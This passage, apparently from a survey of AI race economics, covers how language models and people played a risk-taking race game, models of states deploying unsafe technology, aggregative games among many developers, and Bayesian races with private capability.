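Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The next table compares five of them with the human players and with the prediction of Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread. The prediction assumes strong selection, where players nearly always adopt whichever strategy has the highest payoff.

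| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human averages, but it responded to different features of the game. Pham and colleagues measured how much each feature helped to predict the next choice. The rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, although it chose Unsafe much less often than they did.

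The results for Claude Opus 5 show how such measures can mislead. The model chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and so did its rival, which was a copy of it. The rival's last move therefore indicated which risk level applied. This is why that move carried 43 percent of the weight for this model too, although the figure looks like a strong response to the rival.

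It is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that put the player there. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, consistent with the idea that players take more risks when they fall behind. When a prompt described its company's executive as willing to take large risks, the order reversed, to 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Pham and colleagues think this is probably a selection effect, since choosing Unsafe puts a player in the lead. The same problem affects the human data. To measure best responses, an experimenter would have to assign positions and rivals' moves at random.

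It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent. A model that can't keep track of who is ahead can't choose a best response to its position, even if its moves look strategic.

Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If developers let AI agents make such decisions, the agents' responses to a rival may therefore depend heavily on how the developers describe the task.

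## Two states deciding whether to deploy before the technology is safe

In a Tullock contest, a lab that is far behind slows down, but it could instead gamble on deploying what it already has before anyone knows how to make it safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) model two rival states facing this choice over a new security technology, such as swarms of autonomous drones or an AI system that assesses whether an attack is coming. Research advances randomly at a fixed rate, so each state decides only when to deploy and which version.

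Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α. Both states see both levels. Each then decides whether to wait or deploy, without knowing the other's decision. A state at level 1 can deploy only a basic version. At level 2 it can choose between the basic version and an advanced one, and at level 3 it can deploy without any danger.

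A deployment below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race may go on. The chance of disaster depends on how well the state understands what it deploys. This chance is δ₀ for the most capable version the state can build and a smaller δ₁ for a version one level below that. The chance of a harmless failure is σ₁ for the basic version and a smaller σ₂ for the advanced one. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides which state goes first.

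The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. The number e, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity, lies between 0 and 1, so even bitter rivals prefer losing to a disaster. (These are the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues' model with 1 subtracted from each.) As long as the race eventually ends,

payoff = −(chance of disaster) − e × (chance of losing).

The model often has several equilibria. Stafford and colleagues consider those in which both states follow the same rule, based only on the two knowledge levels, and they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster. The risks below follow the same convention.

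### Why enmity pushes every choice the same way

Suppose both states are at level 2. If they both wait until one reaches level 3, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth −e/2. A state that deploys the advanced version once, while its rival waits, gets −δ₀ − σ₂e/2 instead. Its gain from deploying is therefore

(1 − σ₂)e/2 − δ₀.

The gain from deploying the basic version instead of waiting is (1 − σ₁)e/2 − δ₁, and the gain from deploying the advanced version instead of the basic one is (σ₁ − σ₂)e/2 − (δ₀ − δ₁). Both gains rise with enmity, e, because a more capable version lowers the chance of losing and e is how much losing reduces a state's payoff. A state's payoff therefore has increasing differences in enmity and the capability of what it deploys, so when its rival waits, greater enmity never leads it to choose a less capable version.

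With σ₁ = 0.75, σ₂ = 0.05, δ₁ = 0.06 and δ₀ = 0.20, the gain from deploying the advanced version is 0.475e − 0.20, which is zero when enmity e is about 0.42. Raising enmity from 0.40 to 0.45 makes both states deploy instead of waiting, which raises the risk of disaster from zero to 21 percent. The first attempt causes a disaster 20 percent of the time, and a second attempt adds 1 percentage point. Any further rise in enmity has no effect, since both states already deploy their most capable version.

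The states' choices also reinforce each other. At e = 0.4, a state loses 0.01 by deploying the advanced version if its rival waits, but gains about 0.14 if its rival deploys it too, because waiting would then leave the rival a 75 percent chance of winning unopposed. Both states waiting and both deploying are therefore equilibria. Stafford and colleagues find the widest gap between the safest and riskiest equilibria where the temptation to deploy is moderate, because each state then waits only if it expects the other to wait.

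Enmity affects the chance of disaster only through the states' choices, so it has no direct effect that could offset the effect of those choices. This does not prove that enmity raises the risk, because an extra deployment can also prevent a disaster by ending the race before the rival deploys. Stafford and colleagues report that enmity raises the risk whenever it has any effect, and they call the finding "quite robust", but they do not state it as a proposition.

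### When a safer technology is more dangerous

A fall in δ₀ makes the advanced version safer and raises the gain from deploying it by the same amount. As before, safety and deployment are complements, so a state is more willing to deploy the advanced technology when it is safer. But a lower δ₀ also directly reduces the chance of disaster. The next table shows both effects, with the other numbers from the example unchanged.

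| Chance that the advanced version causes a disaster | Risk at enmity 0.4 | Risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 21% |
| 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 7% | 7% | 7% |

At enmity 0.4, cutting the danger of the advanced version from 20 to 10 percent raises the risk of disaster from zero to 10.5 percent. Neither state was using that version before, so the improvement removes no existing risk and only raises the gain from deploying, from −0.01 to 0.09. Each state's payoff falls from −0.20 to about −0.28, so both would be better off without the improvement. At enmity 0.6, both states were already deploying the advanced version, so the same improvement halves the risk.

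At enmity 0.4, the states stop waiting once δ₀ falls below 19 percent, and every improvement beyond that point lowers the risk. At enmity 0.3, the threshold is about 14 percent. Less hostile states keep waiting at lower values of δ₀, so the technology has to become safer before improvements start to help. As with cautious developers, a small safety advance may help least when relations between states are fairly good.

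Stafford and colleagues prove a variant of this result for two states at level 2, provided that δ₁ is low and the basic version performs neither too well nor too badly. In this variant, the states use the basic version until the advanced one becomes safe enough, so some risk remains throughout. They find the same pattern computationally when one state is a level behind. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the leader and the laggard both wait if δ₀ is above about 20 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys the basic version, and below 17 percent both states deploy the most capable version they have.

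The leader switches at 20 percent, even though the basic version has become no safer for it, because it now expects both states to use the advanced version if the laggard catches up. It therefore tries to win before that happens. Caution is complementary across periods, since expecting caution later makes caution now more worthwhile.

The reversal depends on the states initially holding back from deployment. If the states in the example with enmity 0.4 and δ₀ at 20 percent are instead in the equilibrium where both deploy, halving δ₀ lowers the risk from 21 to 10.5 percent, as it does for more hostile states. Predicting the effect of a safety advance therefore requires knowing whether states already use the technology it improves.

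Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states use it instead of a riskier one. The complementarity is missing here, because a lower δ₁ makes the basic version more attractive than waiting but also makes the advanced version less attractive relative to the basic one. A state's choice could therefore move up or down. If the advanced version offers little extra, states may well choose the basic one, as Stafford and colleagues hope. But in the example with enmity 0.4 and δ₀ at 20 percent, cutting δ₁ from 6 to 4 percent backfires. A state now gains 0.01 by deploying the basic version while its rival waits, so waiting by both is no longer an equilibrium. Deploying the basic version is not an equilibrium for both states either, since each would gain by switching to the advanced one. Both end up deploying the advanced version,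 at a risk of 21 percent.

"Safer" can also mean that safety research is progressing faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lower hazard makes restraint harder to sustain, as it does here, but faster safety research makes it easier, because racing then brings a smaller growth advantage over keeping pace with safety.

### When a laggard catches up

Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other is still at level 1. The laggard's basic version is the most capable one it can build, so using it causes a disaster with probability δ₀. If the laggard reaches level 2, that probability falls to δ₁. Whether catching up lowers the overall risk of disaster depends, as before, on whether the laggard was already using the basic version.

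In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01, σ₂ = 0.75 and α = 0.01. If σ₁ is 0.86, a laggard that deploys has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster. A laggard that waits is likely to lose, and at enmity 0.9 a disaster is only 0.1 worse for it than losing. The extra danger from deploying lowers its expected payoff by 0.11 × 0.1, or 0.011, while the chance of winning raises it by 0.03 × 0.9, or 0.027, so the laggard deploys. At enmity 0.7 the loss is 0.033 and the gain is 0.021, so it waits.

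| Enmity | Leader at level 2 | Laggard at level 1 | Both at level 2 | Risk with a gap | Risk when level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Waits | Waits | Wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Waits | Waits | Deploy basic version | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.70 | Deploys basic version | Waits | Deploy basic version | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | Deploys basic version | Deploys basic version | Deploy basic version | 41% | 6.8% |

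At moderate enmity, the laggard starts deploying when it catches up, and the risk rises, though only slightly at 0.70. At enmity 0.90, the laggard deploys even while behind, and catching up cuts the risk from 41 to 6.8 percent. Raising enmity never lowers the risk in either column. The laggard deploys while behind only if it is also capable enough. If its deployment had a 1 percent chance of winning instead of 3 (σ₁ = 0.88), it would wait even at enmity 0.90, and the risk with a gap would be about 8 percent.

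Stafford and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the product e(1 − σ₁), so a more capable laggard needs less enmity to deploy before the technology is safe. The race is safer when the two states are level if the product is above a certain value, and safer with a gap between them if it is below. Once the product falls to 2δ₁, neither state deploys early. The proof requires a low δ₁, an intermediate δ₀, and research that is either very slow or very fast.

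A laggard that is sure to lose if it waits gains (1 − σ₁)e − δ₀ from one deployment. A state that is level with its rival gains (1 − σ₁)e/2 − δ₁ if the rival waits. More knowledge therefore makes deployment less dangerous, but it also improves the state's prospects if it waits, which halves the first term. In the example, the safety effect is larger at every level of enmity, so knowledge and deployment are complements. If δ₁ is close to δ₀, the complementarity can fail, and a desperate laggard may stop deploying once it catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove that with a high enough δ₁, two states at level 2 don't deploy, while a hostile and capable laggard still does.

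There is little direct evidence on whether competitors that are behind take more risks out of desperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players made fewer unsafe choices when ahead and more when they fell behind, but the finding was exploratory, and a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk.

If a dangerous laggard is about to gamble, other countries could help it catch up or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues mention both possibilities but warn against treating either as a general rule. A little help could be the worst choice, because it might turn a weak laggard into one that is still behind but capable enough to gamble. They think reducing enmity by building institutions that foster trust may be more effective. This advice has the firmest support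 in the model because following it doesn't require knowing how capable the laggard is.

A leader can also attach conditions to its help. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain like the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the dangerous part of the race. Paying the laggard would work less well, because the laggard can foresee that the leader will have no reason to keep paying once it is far enough ahead. Shared knowledge leaves the laggard able to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

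### Which results survive a change in the rules

The sudden jump from zero to 19 percent in the safety example depends on states having only a few versions to choose from. When a state can adjust capability smoothly, a small safety advance usually leads to a small response. Modeling Cooperation's interactive model, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe helped to create, lets states adjust smoothly, and risk rises overall only under the restrictive conditions described earlier. The prediction that some of the safety benefit will be lost is therefore much more robust than the prediction that risk will rise overall. Discrete knowledge levels also exaggerate the importance of catching up completely. Stafford and colleagues expect a laggard to become more cautious as the gap shrinks, even if it doesn't close.

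The rule that the more capable version goes first gives each state an extra reason to choose that version, since winning prevents the other state from causing a disaster in that period. Stafford and colleagues expect similar results without this rule, because winning would still prevent disasters in later periods. In the example, the rule doesn't affect when a state would stop waiting, because if its rival is waiting, there is no other deployment to go ahead of.

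They also worked through three larger changes:

- **Private disasters.** If a disaster harms only the state that causes it, a state no longer has a reason to deploy just to stop its rival from doing so. The results about safety improvements and catching up still hold.
- **No safe level.** If even level 3 carries the usual danger, waiting is less attractive. The results are largely similar, and a large gap is more dangerous than a small one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable.
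- **More than two states.** Both results still hold. With three states and intermediate values of enmity and capability, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader.

States can't choose how much effort to put into research in any of these versions. Stafford and colleagues note that if staying in the race were expensive enough, a state might deploy a dangerous system just to end the race. They think this would be rare, because a country can't easily shift a large part of its economy into research.

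## Many developers with limited resources

A race with ten developers is harder to analyze than a race with two, because each developer responds to nine rivals who are also responding to one another. The problem stays manageable in an aggregative game, where each developer's payoff depends only on its own choice and the total of everyone's choices. The economist Reinhard Selten first studied such games in 1970.

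### Starting from the total

Suppose three labs each have 8 units of compute and can give some of it to safety research that they all share. A lab's payoff is the compute it keeps multiplied by the total given by all three, Q. Each lab gains by giving more until the amount it keeps has fallen to Q.

Solving for the total first is easier than working out how each lab responds to the other two and solving three equations together. If the total is Q, each lab keeps Q and gives 8 − Q. The three labs together then give 3(8 − Q), which equals Q only if Q is 6, so each lab gives 2. This method still requires only one equation with thirty labs, or with labs that have different budgets. Economists call the rule "give 8 − Q" a backward reply, because it works back from the total to the choice consistent with that total.

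Acemoglu and Jensen (2013), in *Aggregate comparative statics*, allow any total formed by adding up increasing functions of the players' choices and then applying an increasing function to the result, not just a plain sum. A product of positive numbers qualifies, since its logarithm is a sum. If labs cause accidents independently, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is such a product.

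### Signs when efforts are substitutes

In the example, each lab gives half a unit less when the others give one unit more, so contributions are strategic substitutes. Supermodular methods don't apply, and with three labs we can't reverse one lab's scale to make them apply. The next table shows four changes to the example.

| | Lab 1 gives | Labs 2 and 3 give together | Total research from all sources |
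|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Government adds 4 units | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A fourth lab enters | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Lab 1's budget rises to 12 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Every lab's budget rises to 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The government supplies 4 units, but the labs cut back by 3, so shared research grows by only 1. Acemoglu and Jensen prove that part of this pattern holds in every aggregative game with strategic substitutes:

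- An outside addition to the total, which affects all players at once, never raises the players' own combined effort.
- The entry of a new player never raises the combined effort of the existing players.
- A change that makes effort more worthwhile for one player never lowers that player's effort and never raises the combined effort of the others.

If there are several equilibria, the results compare the highest ones with each other and the lowest ones with each other. The players' choices must be bounded, and payoffs must be continuous but need not be smooth or concave.

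The proof of the third result avoids the difficulty with three labs by treating all of Lab 1's rivals as one. When Lab 1 does more, their combined effort falls. This leaves two variables that move in opposite directions, so reversing the scale of one works as it did with two labs. The theorem therefore predicts only the rivals' combined effort, and one rival might do more while the others do much less.

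Luis Corchón had derived similar results in 1994 under stronger assumptions. He required best responses to slope downward by less than one for one, and his conditions ensured a single equilibrium. These conditions also let him predict that when a new player enters, each existing player does less, the total rises and each existing player's payoff falls.

Without such assumptions, the total can fall when a player enters. The earlier data center, for example, has a speed of 4 and is worthwhile only if rivals' combined speed is below 3. If a newcomer arrives with a speed of 3, the lab that owns the data center shuts it down. That lab's effort falls, as the theorem requires, but total speed also falls, from 4 to 3.

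### Predicting the overall total

The last column of the table often matters most for risk, but the results for substitutes don't determine its direction. They also don't cover a tax or subsidy that changes every player's incentives. Acemoglu and Jensen have a second set of results for these cases, which doesn't require efforts to be substitutes or complements. If a change makes effort more worthwhile for any or all of the players, or if a new player enters, total effort can't fall.

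These results require smooth, single-peaked payoffs and a condition called local solvability. In the version that is easiest to use, we hold the total fixed and look at a player's gain from a little more effort. Wherever that gain is zero, it must fall as the player's own effort rises. Each total is then consistent with only one level of effort for each player, and that level changes smoothly with the total.

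The data center violates the condition. If total speed is 5, the lab might be staying out while its rivals' speeds add up to 5, or running the data center while they add up to 1. Both are best responses, so the total doesn't determine what the lab does. As a result, a small change elsewhere can make the total jump in the wrong direction.

A contest meets the condition if the cost of effort is at least as convex as the function that turns effort into success. In Loury's race, a lab's success rate is its speed and its cost is the square of its speed, so the condition holds. A larger prize for any lab, or the entry of another lab, therefore never lowers the total speed in that race, even if the labs differ.

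### A new player in a contest

The Tullock contest, in which speeds are complements for the leader and substitutes for the laggard, also meets the condition. If a player values the prize at V and total effort is Q, the effort consistent with that total is Q − Q²/V. Dividing by Q gives the player's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 − Q/V.

The players' chances of winning must add up to one. With n players and a prize of 100, this means n(1 − Q/100) = 1, so total effort Q is 100(n − 1)/n.

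Suppose outsiders bear all the harm from a disaster. In one version, each unit of any developer's effort adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. In the other, only the winner's system is dangerous, and each unit of the winner's effort adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster.

| Number of players | Total effort | Effort per player | Risk from total effort | Risk from the winner's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
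| 2 | 50 | 25 | 39% | 25% |
| 3 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 49% | 22% |
| 4 | 75 | 18.75 | 53% | 19% |

Adding a third player raises the risk in one column and lowers it in the other, though the players behave the same way in both. Which column applies depends on where the danger comes from, so evidence about how labs respond to competition could not settle it. Gan likewise finds cases in which each lab slows down as others enter but the overall risk rises.

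The formula for the chance of winning also explains why a higher prize for one player raises the total. At any given total, the higher prize raises that player's chance, so the players' chances would add up to more than one. The total must rise to bring the sum back to one.

Each of the others then speeds up or slows down depending, as before, on whether its chance of winning is above or below one half. Acemoglu and Jensen call a player "dominant" if its chance is above one half, meaning it is more likely to win than all the others combined.

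In the earlier example, the leader and laggard value the prize at 100 and 25 and choose speeds of 16 and 4. If a second laggard enters, also with a prize of 25, total speed rises from 20 to 22.2. The leader speeds up to 17.3 and the first laggard slows to 2.5. A regulator who watched only one of these two labs would conclude that competition makes labs race harder if it watched the leader, and less hard if it watched the laggard.

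### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Players in these contests can always spend more to increase their effort. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm has limited resources and must take from safety whatever it adds to speed. *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita 2026) describes an earlier version of this model. Each firm finishes at a random time, and the chance of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at the firm that reaches AGI first. If a catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize.

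The simplest formulas that fit this description are similar to those for Lee and Wilde's race. Each of n firms has resources R and chooses a speed x, which is its yearly rate of success. The rest goes to safety. Let the chance of doom if a firm wins be p = x/R, the share of its resources that it spends on speed. With a prize V, a loss L and a discount rate r,

payoff of firm i = [V x_i(1 − p_i) − L(x₁p₁ + … + x_n p_n)] / (r + x₁ + … + x_n).

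At the best speed,

V(1 − 2p) − 2Lp = payoff.

The left side is a firm's gain from a slightly higher success rate, after allowing for the extra danger of its own system. As in Lee and Wilde's race, a firm that expects less from the race has less to lose by ending it, so here it takes more risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. In the model, each of n identical firms sharing the pool has a 1/n chance of the prize but suffers from every catastrophe, whoever causes it. With more firms, the race is worth less to each of them, so each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The next table uses V = 10, L = 5, r = 0.1 and a pool of 0.8.

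| Number of firms | Speed of each firm | Total speed | Expected wait for AGI | Risk of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 6.6 years | 19.0% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 4.4 years | 28.3% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 3.8 years | 33.3% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 3.5 years | 35.8% |

As in the Tullock contest with two or more players, each firm slows down while the total speed rises. But here the firms also become more dangerous as they slow down, because their safety work shrinks faster than their speed. The winner's speed would therefore be a misleading sign of its caution.

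### The critical number of firms

Now suppose each firm's resources grow while the number of firms stays the same. If firms kept the same share in speed, AGI would simply arrive sooner. Whether a firm welcomes that depends on what it expects from AGI. A firm wins the prize safely with probability (1 − p)/n and suffers doom with probability p, so AGI is worth

(1 − p)V/n − pL

to it. If this is positive, an earlier arrival makes the race more valuable, so firms have more to lose and shift resources toward safety. If it is negative, an earlier arrival makes a bad prospect worse, and firms shift resources toward speed.

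At the dividing line AGI is worth nothing to a firm, so its payoff is zero. The condition for the best speed then gives p = V/(2(V + L)). Putting this into (1 − p)V = npL gives the critical number of firms:

n = 2 + V/L.

With V = 10 and L = 5, the critical number is four. The condition (1 − p)V = npL holds for any formula in which danger depends only on the share spent on speed, but the critical number depends on the formula.

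| Number of firms | Risk if each has 0.2 | Risk if each has 1 | Wait if each has 0.2 | Wait if each has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 17.7% | 19.0 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 29.7% | 26.8% | 8.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.8 years | 0.75 years |
| 8 | 36.2% | 36.7% | 1.7 years | 0.34 years |

The wait shortens in every row, consistent with the general result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. When a firm has more resources, its old speed uses a smaller share of them and is therefore safer, which makes going faster more attractive. The risk falls in the rows above the critical number and rises slightly in the row below it.

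The size of these changes depends entirely on how impatient firms are. If firms didn't discount the future, they wouldn't care when AGI arrived, and their resources would have no effect on the risk. The model also assumes that doubling both speed and safety leaves the danger unchanged, which is the borderline case, θβ = α, in Jensen and colleagues' model of compute prices. If greater scale helps safety research on real systems more than the added speed increases the danger, extra resources could also lower the risk when the number of developers is above the critical number.

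When there are more firms than the critical number, they race even though they expect to end up worse off. With eight firms and 0.2 units each, every firm expects a payoff of −0.86. A firm that dropped out would expect −1.51, because it could no longer win the prize but would still suffer from any catastrophe the other seven caused. UChicago Harris offers this as an explanation of why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing heavily in it. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita add that if the players are countries, they also have a motive to stop a rival from winning.

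### Why a single total is not enough

In this game with many players and limited resources, a firm's payoff depends on both the combined speed of all firms, which determines when the race ends, and the sum of each firm's speed multiplied by its danger, which determines the expected loss. Because payoffs depend on these two totals, the game isn't aggregative in Acemoglu and Jensen's sense.

Suppose a firm has two rivals with one unit of resources each. If both choose a speed of 0.2, their combined speed is 0.4 and the second total is 0.08. If one chooses 0.3 and the other 0.1, their combined speed is still 0.4 but the second total is 0.10, so the firm expects a quarter more harm from them. No other single number computed from the two speeds would work either, because the firm's own speed changes how much one rival's speed matters relative to the other's.

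The theorems don't cover the model because each firm chooses between speed and safety. If every firm's system were equally dangerous whatever the firm did, the second total would be a fixed multiple of the first and the game would be aggregative.

Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita instead look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which identical firms all make the same choice. This also reduces the problem to one equation, for the share that each firm spends on speed. The predictions about splitting the resource pool and about the critical number therefore depend on the firms being alike, or nearly so, which is doubtful for an industry with a few large developers and many small ones. Acemoglu and Jensen's results for contests, by contrast, cover players with different costs and prizes.

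### Policies

**Common limits.** Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita find that firms always move faster than is socially optimal, and they consider speed caps as a remedy, which firms may themselves want. If a rule limited each of the eight firms in the example to spending 6.6 percent of its resources on speed, each firm's payoff would rise from −0.86 to 0.43 and the risk would fall from 36.2 to 6.6 percent. Bueno de Mesquita accordingly tells UChicago Harris that an AI company that calls for regulation is not necessarily acting out of public spirit.

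A cap on compute delays AGI, but with fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. With two firms, cutting each firm's resources from 1 to 0.2 raises the risk from 26.8 to 29.7 percent. With eight firms, the same cut lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. The main benefit of a cap would therefore have to come from the delay, for instance if researchers outside the firms used the time to make AI safer. These formulas don't include that benefit.

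**Consolidation.** Having fewer firms lowers the risk, and lowers it further if the remaining firms keep the others' resources. With four firms holding 0.2 units each, closing two cuts the risk from 33.3 to 29.7 percent, while merging the four into two cuts it to 28.3 percent. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The order matters because, in the example, giving eight firms more resources raises the risk. The case for mergers also depends on the assumption that danger rises with the share of resources spent on speed, as the opposite results in Loury's race and Lee and Wilde's race suggest.

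**Commitment.** In these formulas, as in the account by UChicago Harris, a firm slows down when a rival credibly promises caution, because the firm has more to lose when its rival is slower and safer. Suppose two firms have one unit of resources each, and one commits to spending 23 percent on speed instead of 26.8 percent. The other drops to 25.9 percent, and the risk falls to 24.5 percent. The first firm's payoff rises from 1.95 to 1.99, and its rival's rises to 2.24.

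If a firm makes a much larger promise, such as 15 percent, the risk falls to 20.3 percent, but the firm's payoff drops to 1.81. A self-interested firm will therefore promise only a small part of the restraint that would be good for both firms.

**Cautious public entry.** A government could also start its own project and run it more safely than private firms would. According to UChicago Harris, this could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Suppose the public project has a speed of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of causing doom if it wins, and each private firm has 0.2 units of resources.

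| | Two private firms | Eight private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of a private firm's system, before entry | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Danger of a private firm's system, after entry | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| Overall risk, before entry | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Overall risk, after entry | 19.5% | 31.3% |

The public project lowers the overall risk whether there are two private firms or eight, because it sometimes wins. But the private firms become more careful only when there are eight. In that case they expect to lose from AGI, so a project that might end the race safely improves their prospects and gives them a reason to wait. When there are only two, they expect to gain from AGI, so they treat the project as another competitor and cut safety a little.

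## Rivals who do not know each other's capability

Most of the models so far assume that developers know each other's costs, prizes and capabilities, which real labs try to keep secret. If a lab knows something that its rivals don't, the rivals have to form beliefs about what it will do at each capability it might have. An equilibrium then consists of one rule for each lab, which assigns a choice to every capability the lab might have. Economists call a player's private information its type, and a game of this kind a Bayesian game. To predict a lab's safety without observing its capability, an outsider needs to know whether the lab's rule slopes up or down.

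### Safety as a function of capability

Armstrong and colleagues solve their simplest race, in which no team knows even its own capability, and a version in which each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. The rest of the model is the same. The team with the highest score (capability minus safety, s) wins, and e measures enmity, or how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

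Suppose two teams follow the same rule s(x), and that the score rises with capability, so the more capable team wins. If capabilities are uniform between 0 and μ, a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, it also beats a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) above its own, where s′ is the slope of the rule. It meets such a rival with probability ε/(μ(1 − s′)), and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut costs it ε whenever it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when se = x(1 − s′), which gives s = x/(1 + e). With n teams, the rule is

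s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5. The more capable team is more careful because it would probably win anyway, so it more often bears the extra danger itself.

| | Safety at a capability of 1 | Risk of disaster if μ = 1 | Risk of disaster if μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
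| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0.67 | 56% | 3.0% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 67% | 5.3% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0.33 | 72% | 1.3% |

Greater enmity, e, lowers safety at every capability and doesn't change which team wins, so it raises the risk in both columns. Extra teams also lower safety at every capability, but they make the winner more capable on average. When capabilities vary widely (μ = 5), a team takes large risks only if its capability is near the bottom of the range. Five teams are seldom all there at once, so the risk falls even though every team is less careful.

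### Monotone strategies

A monotone strategy is a rule that never assigns a lower choice to a higher type. In this race both the score and safety follow monotone strategies, but only the result for the score holds generally. If a team with capability x aims for a score k, its safety is x − k and its expected payoff is

W(k)(x − k) + what it expects to get if a rival wins,

where W is its chance of winning. For a given score, the last part doesn't depend on x. A higher chance of winning is worth more to a more capable team, which has more safety left at the same score. Score and capability therefore have increasing differences whatever the rivals do, and by Topkis's theorem a more capable team never aims for a lower score.

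A more capable team may still choose less safety. Suppose e = 1, so that losing is worth nothing, and a team has one rival, whose score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The team wins ties. With a capability of 1.2, it chooses full safety and beats only the weaker version of the rival, for an expected payoff of 0.5. To beat the stronger version too, it would have to cut its safety to 0.2. With a capability of 1.6, it can beat both versions with a safety of 0.6, so it chooses that over full safety. When e = 1, this can't happen if W is log-concave, meaning that each extra unit of score raises the chance of winning by a smaller percentage than the last.

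With e = 1, the race is a first-price auction except for the limit on safety. Capability corresponds to what the object is worth to a bidder, the score to the bid, and safety to what the winner keeps after paying. Auctions are the main application in Athey (2001), *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, which covers games where each player's type is a single number and no particular value has positive probability. Suppose each player has finitely many choices, and each player's expected payoff has single crossing in its own choice and type whenever its rivals all use monotone strategies. Then the game has an equilibrium in which every player uses a monotone strategy and nobody randomizes.

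The proof describes each monotone strategy by the types at which the choice increases, which form a short list when there are finitely many choices. Athey shows that the lists describing best responses form a convex set, so a standard fixed-point theorem applies. The result extends to a continuous range of choices if payoffs are continuous, and to several kinds of auction where they are not.

Athey's condition doesn't require the players' choices to be strategic complements or substitutes. Reny (2011) points out in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* that a bidder in a first-price auction might raise its bid if a rival bids slightly more but lower it if the rival bids much more. The condition does rule out some games, though. In one example Athey discusses, Player 1 wants to match Player 2's choice and Player 2 wants to avoid a match. If Player 1's choice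 rises with its type, Player 2's best response falls with its own type. Given the correlated types in the example, no equilibrium exists without randomizing.

David McAdams extended the theorem in *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* to players with several choices and several pieces of private information. His version also requires quasisupermodularity, so that a player's own choices reinforce one another. Reny's version is more general still. It requires only that each player has a monotone best response when rivals use monotone strategies, and that taking the higher choice from any two such responses at every type gives another monotone best response. Single crossing is one way to guarantee that a monotone best response exists.

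Reny also lets the modeler choose how to order types, which matters when some private information has no natural direction. In one example, firms know their own costs and have private information about demand, and good news about demand for one firm may be bad news for another. An equilibrium exists in which prices rise with costs but need not rise with the information about demand. A lab's knowledge of its own capability and its private view of how dangerous the technology is might need similar treatment.

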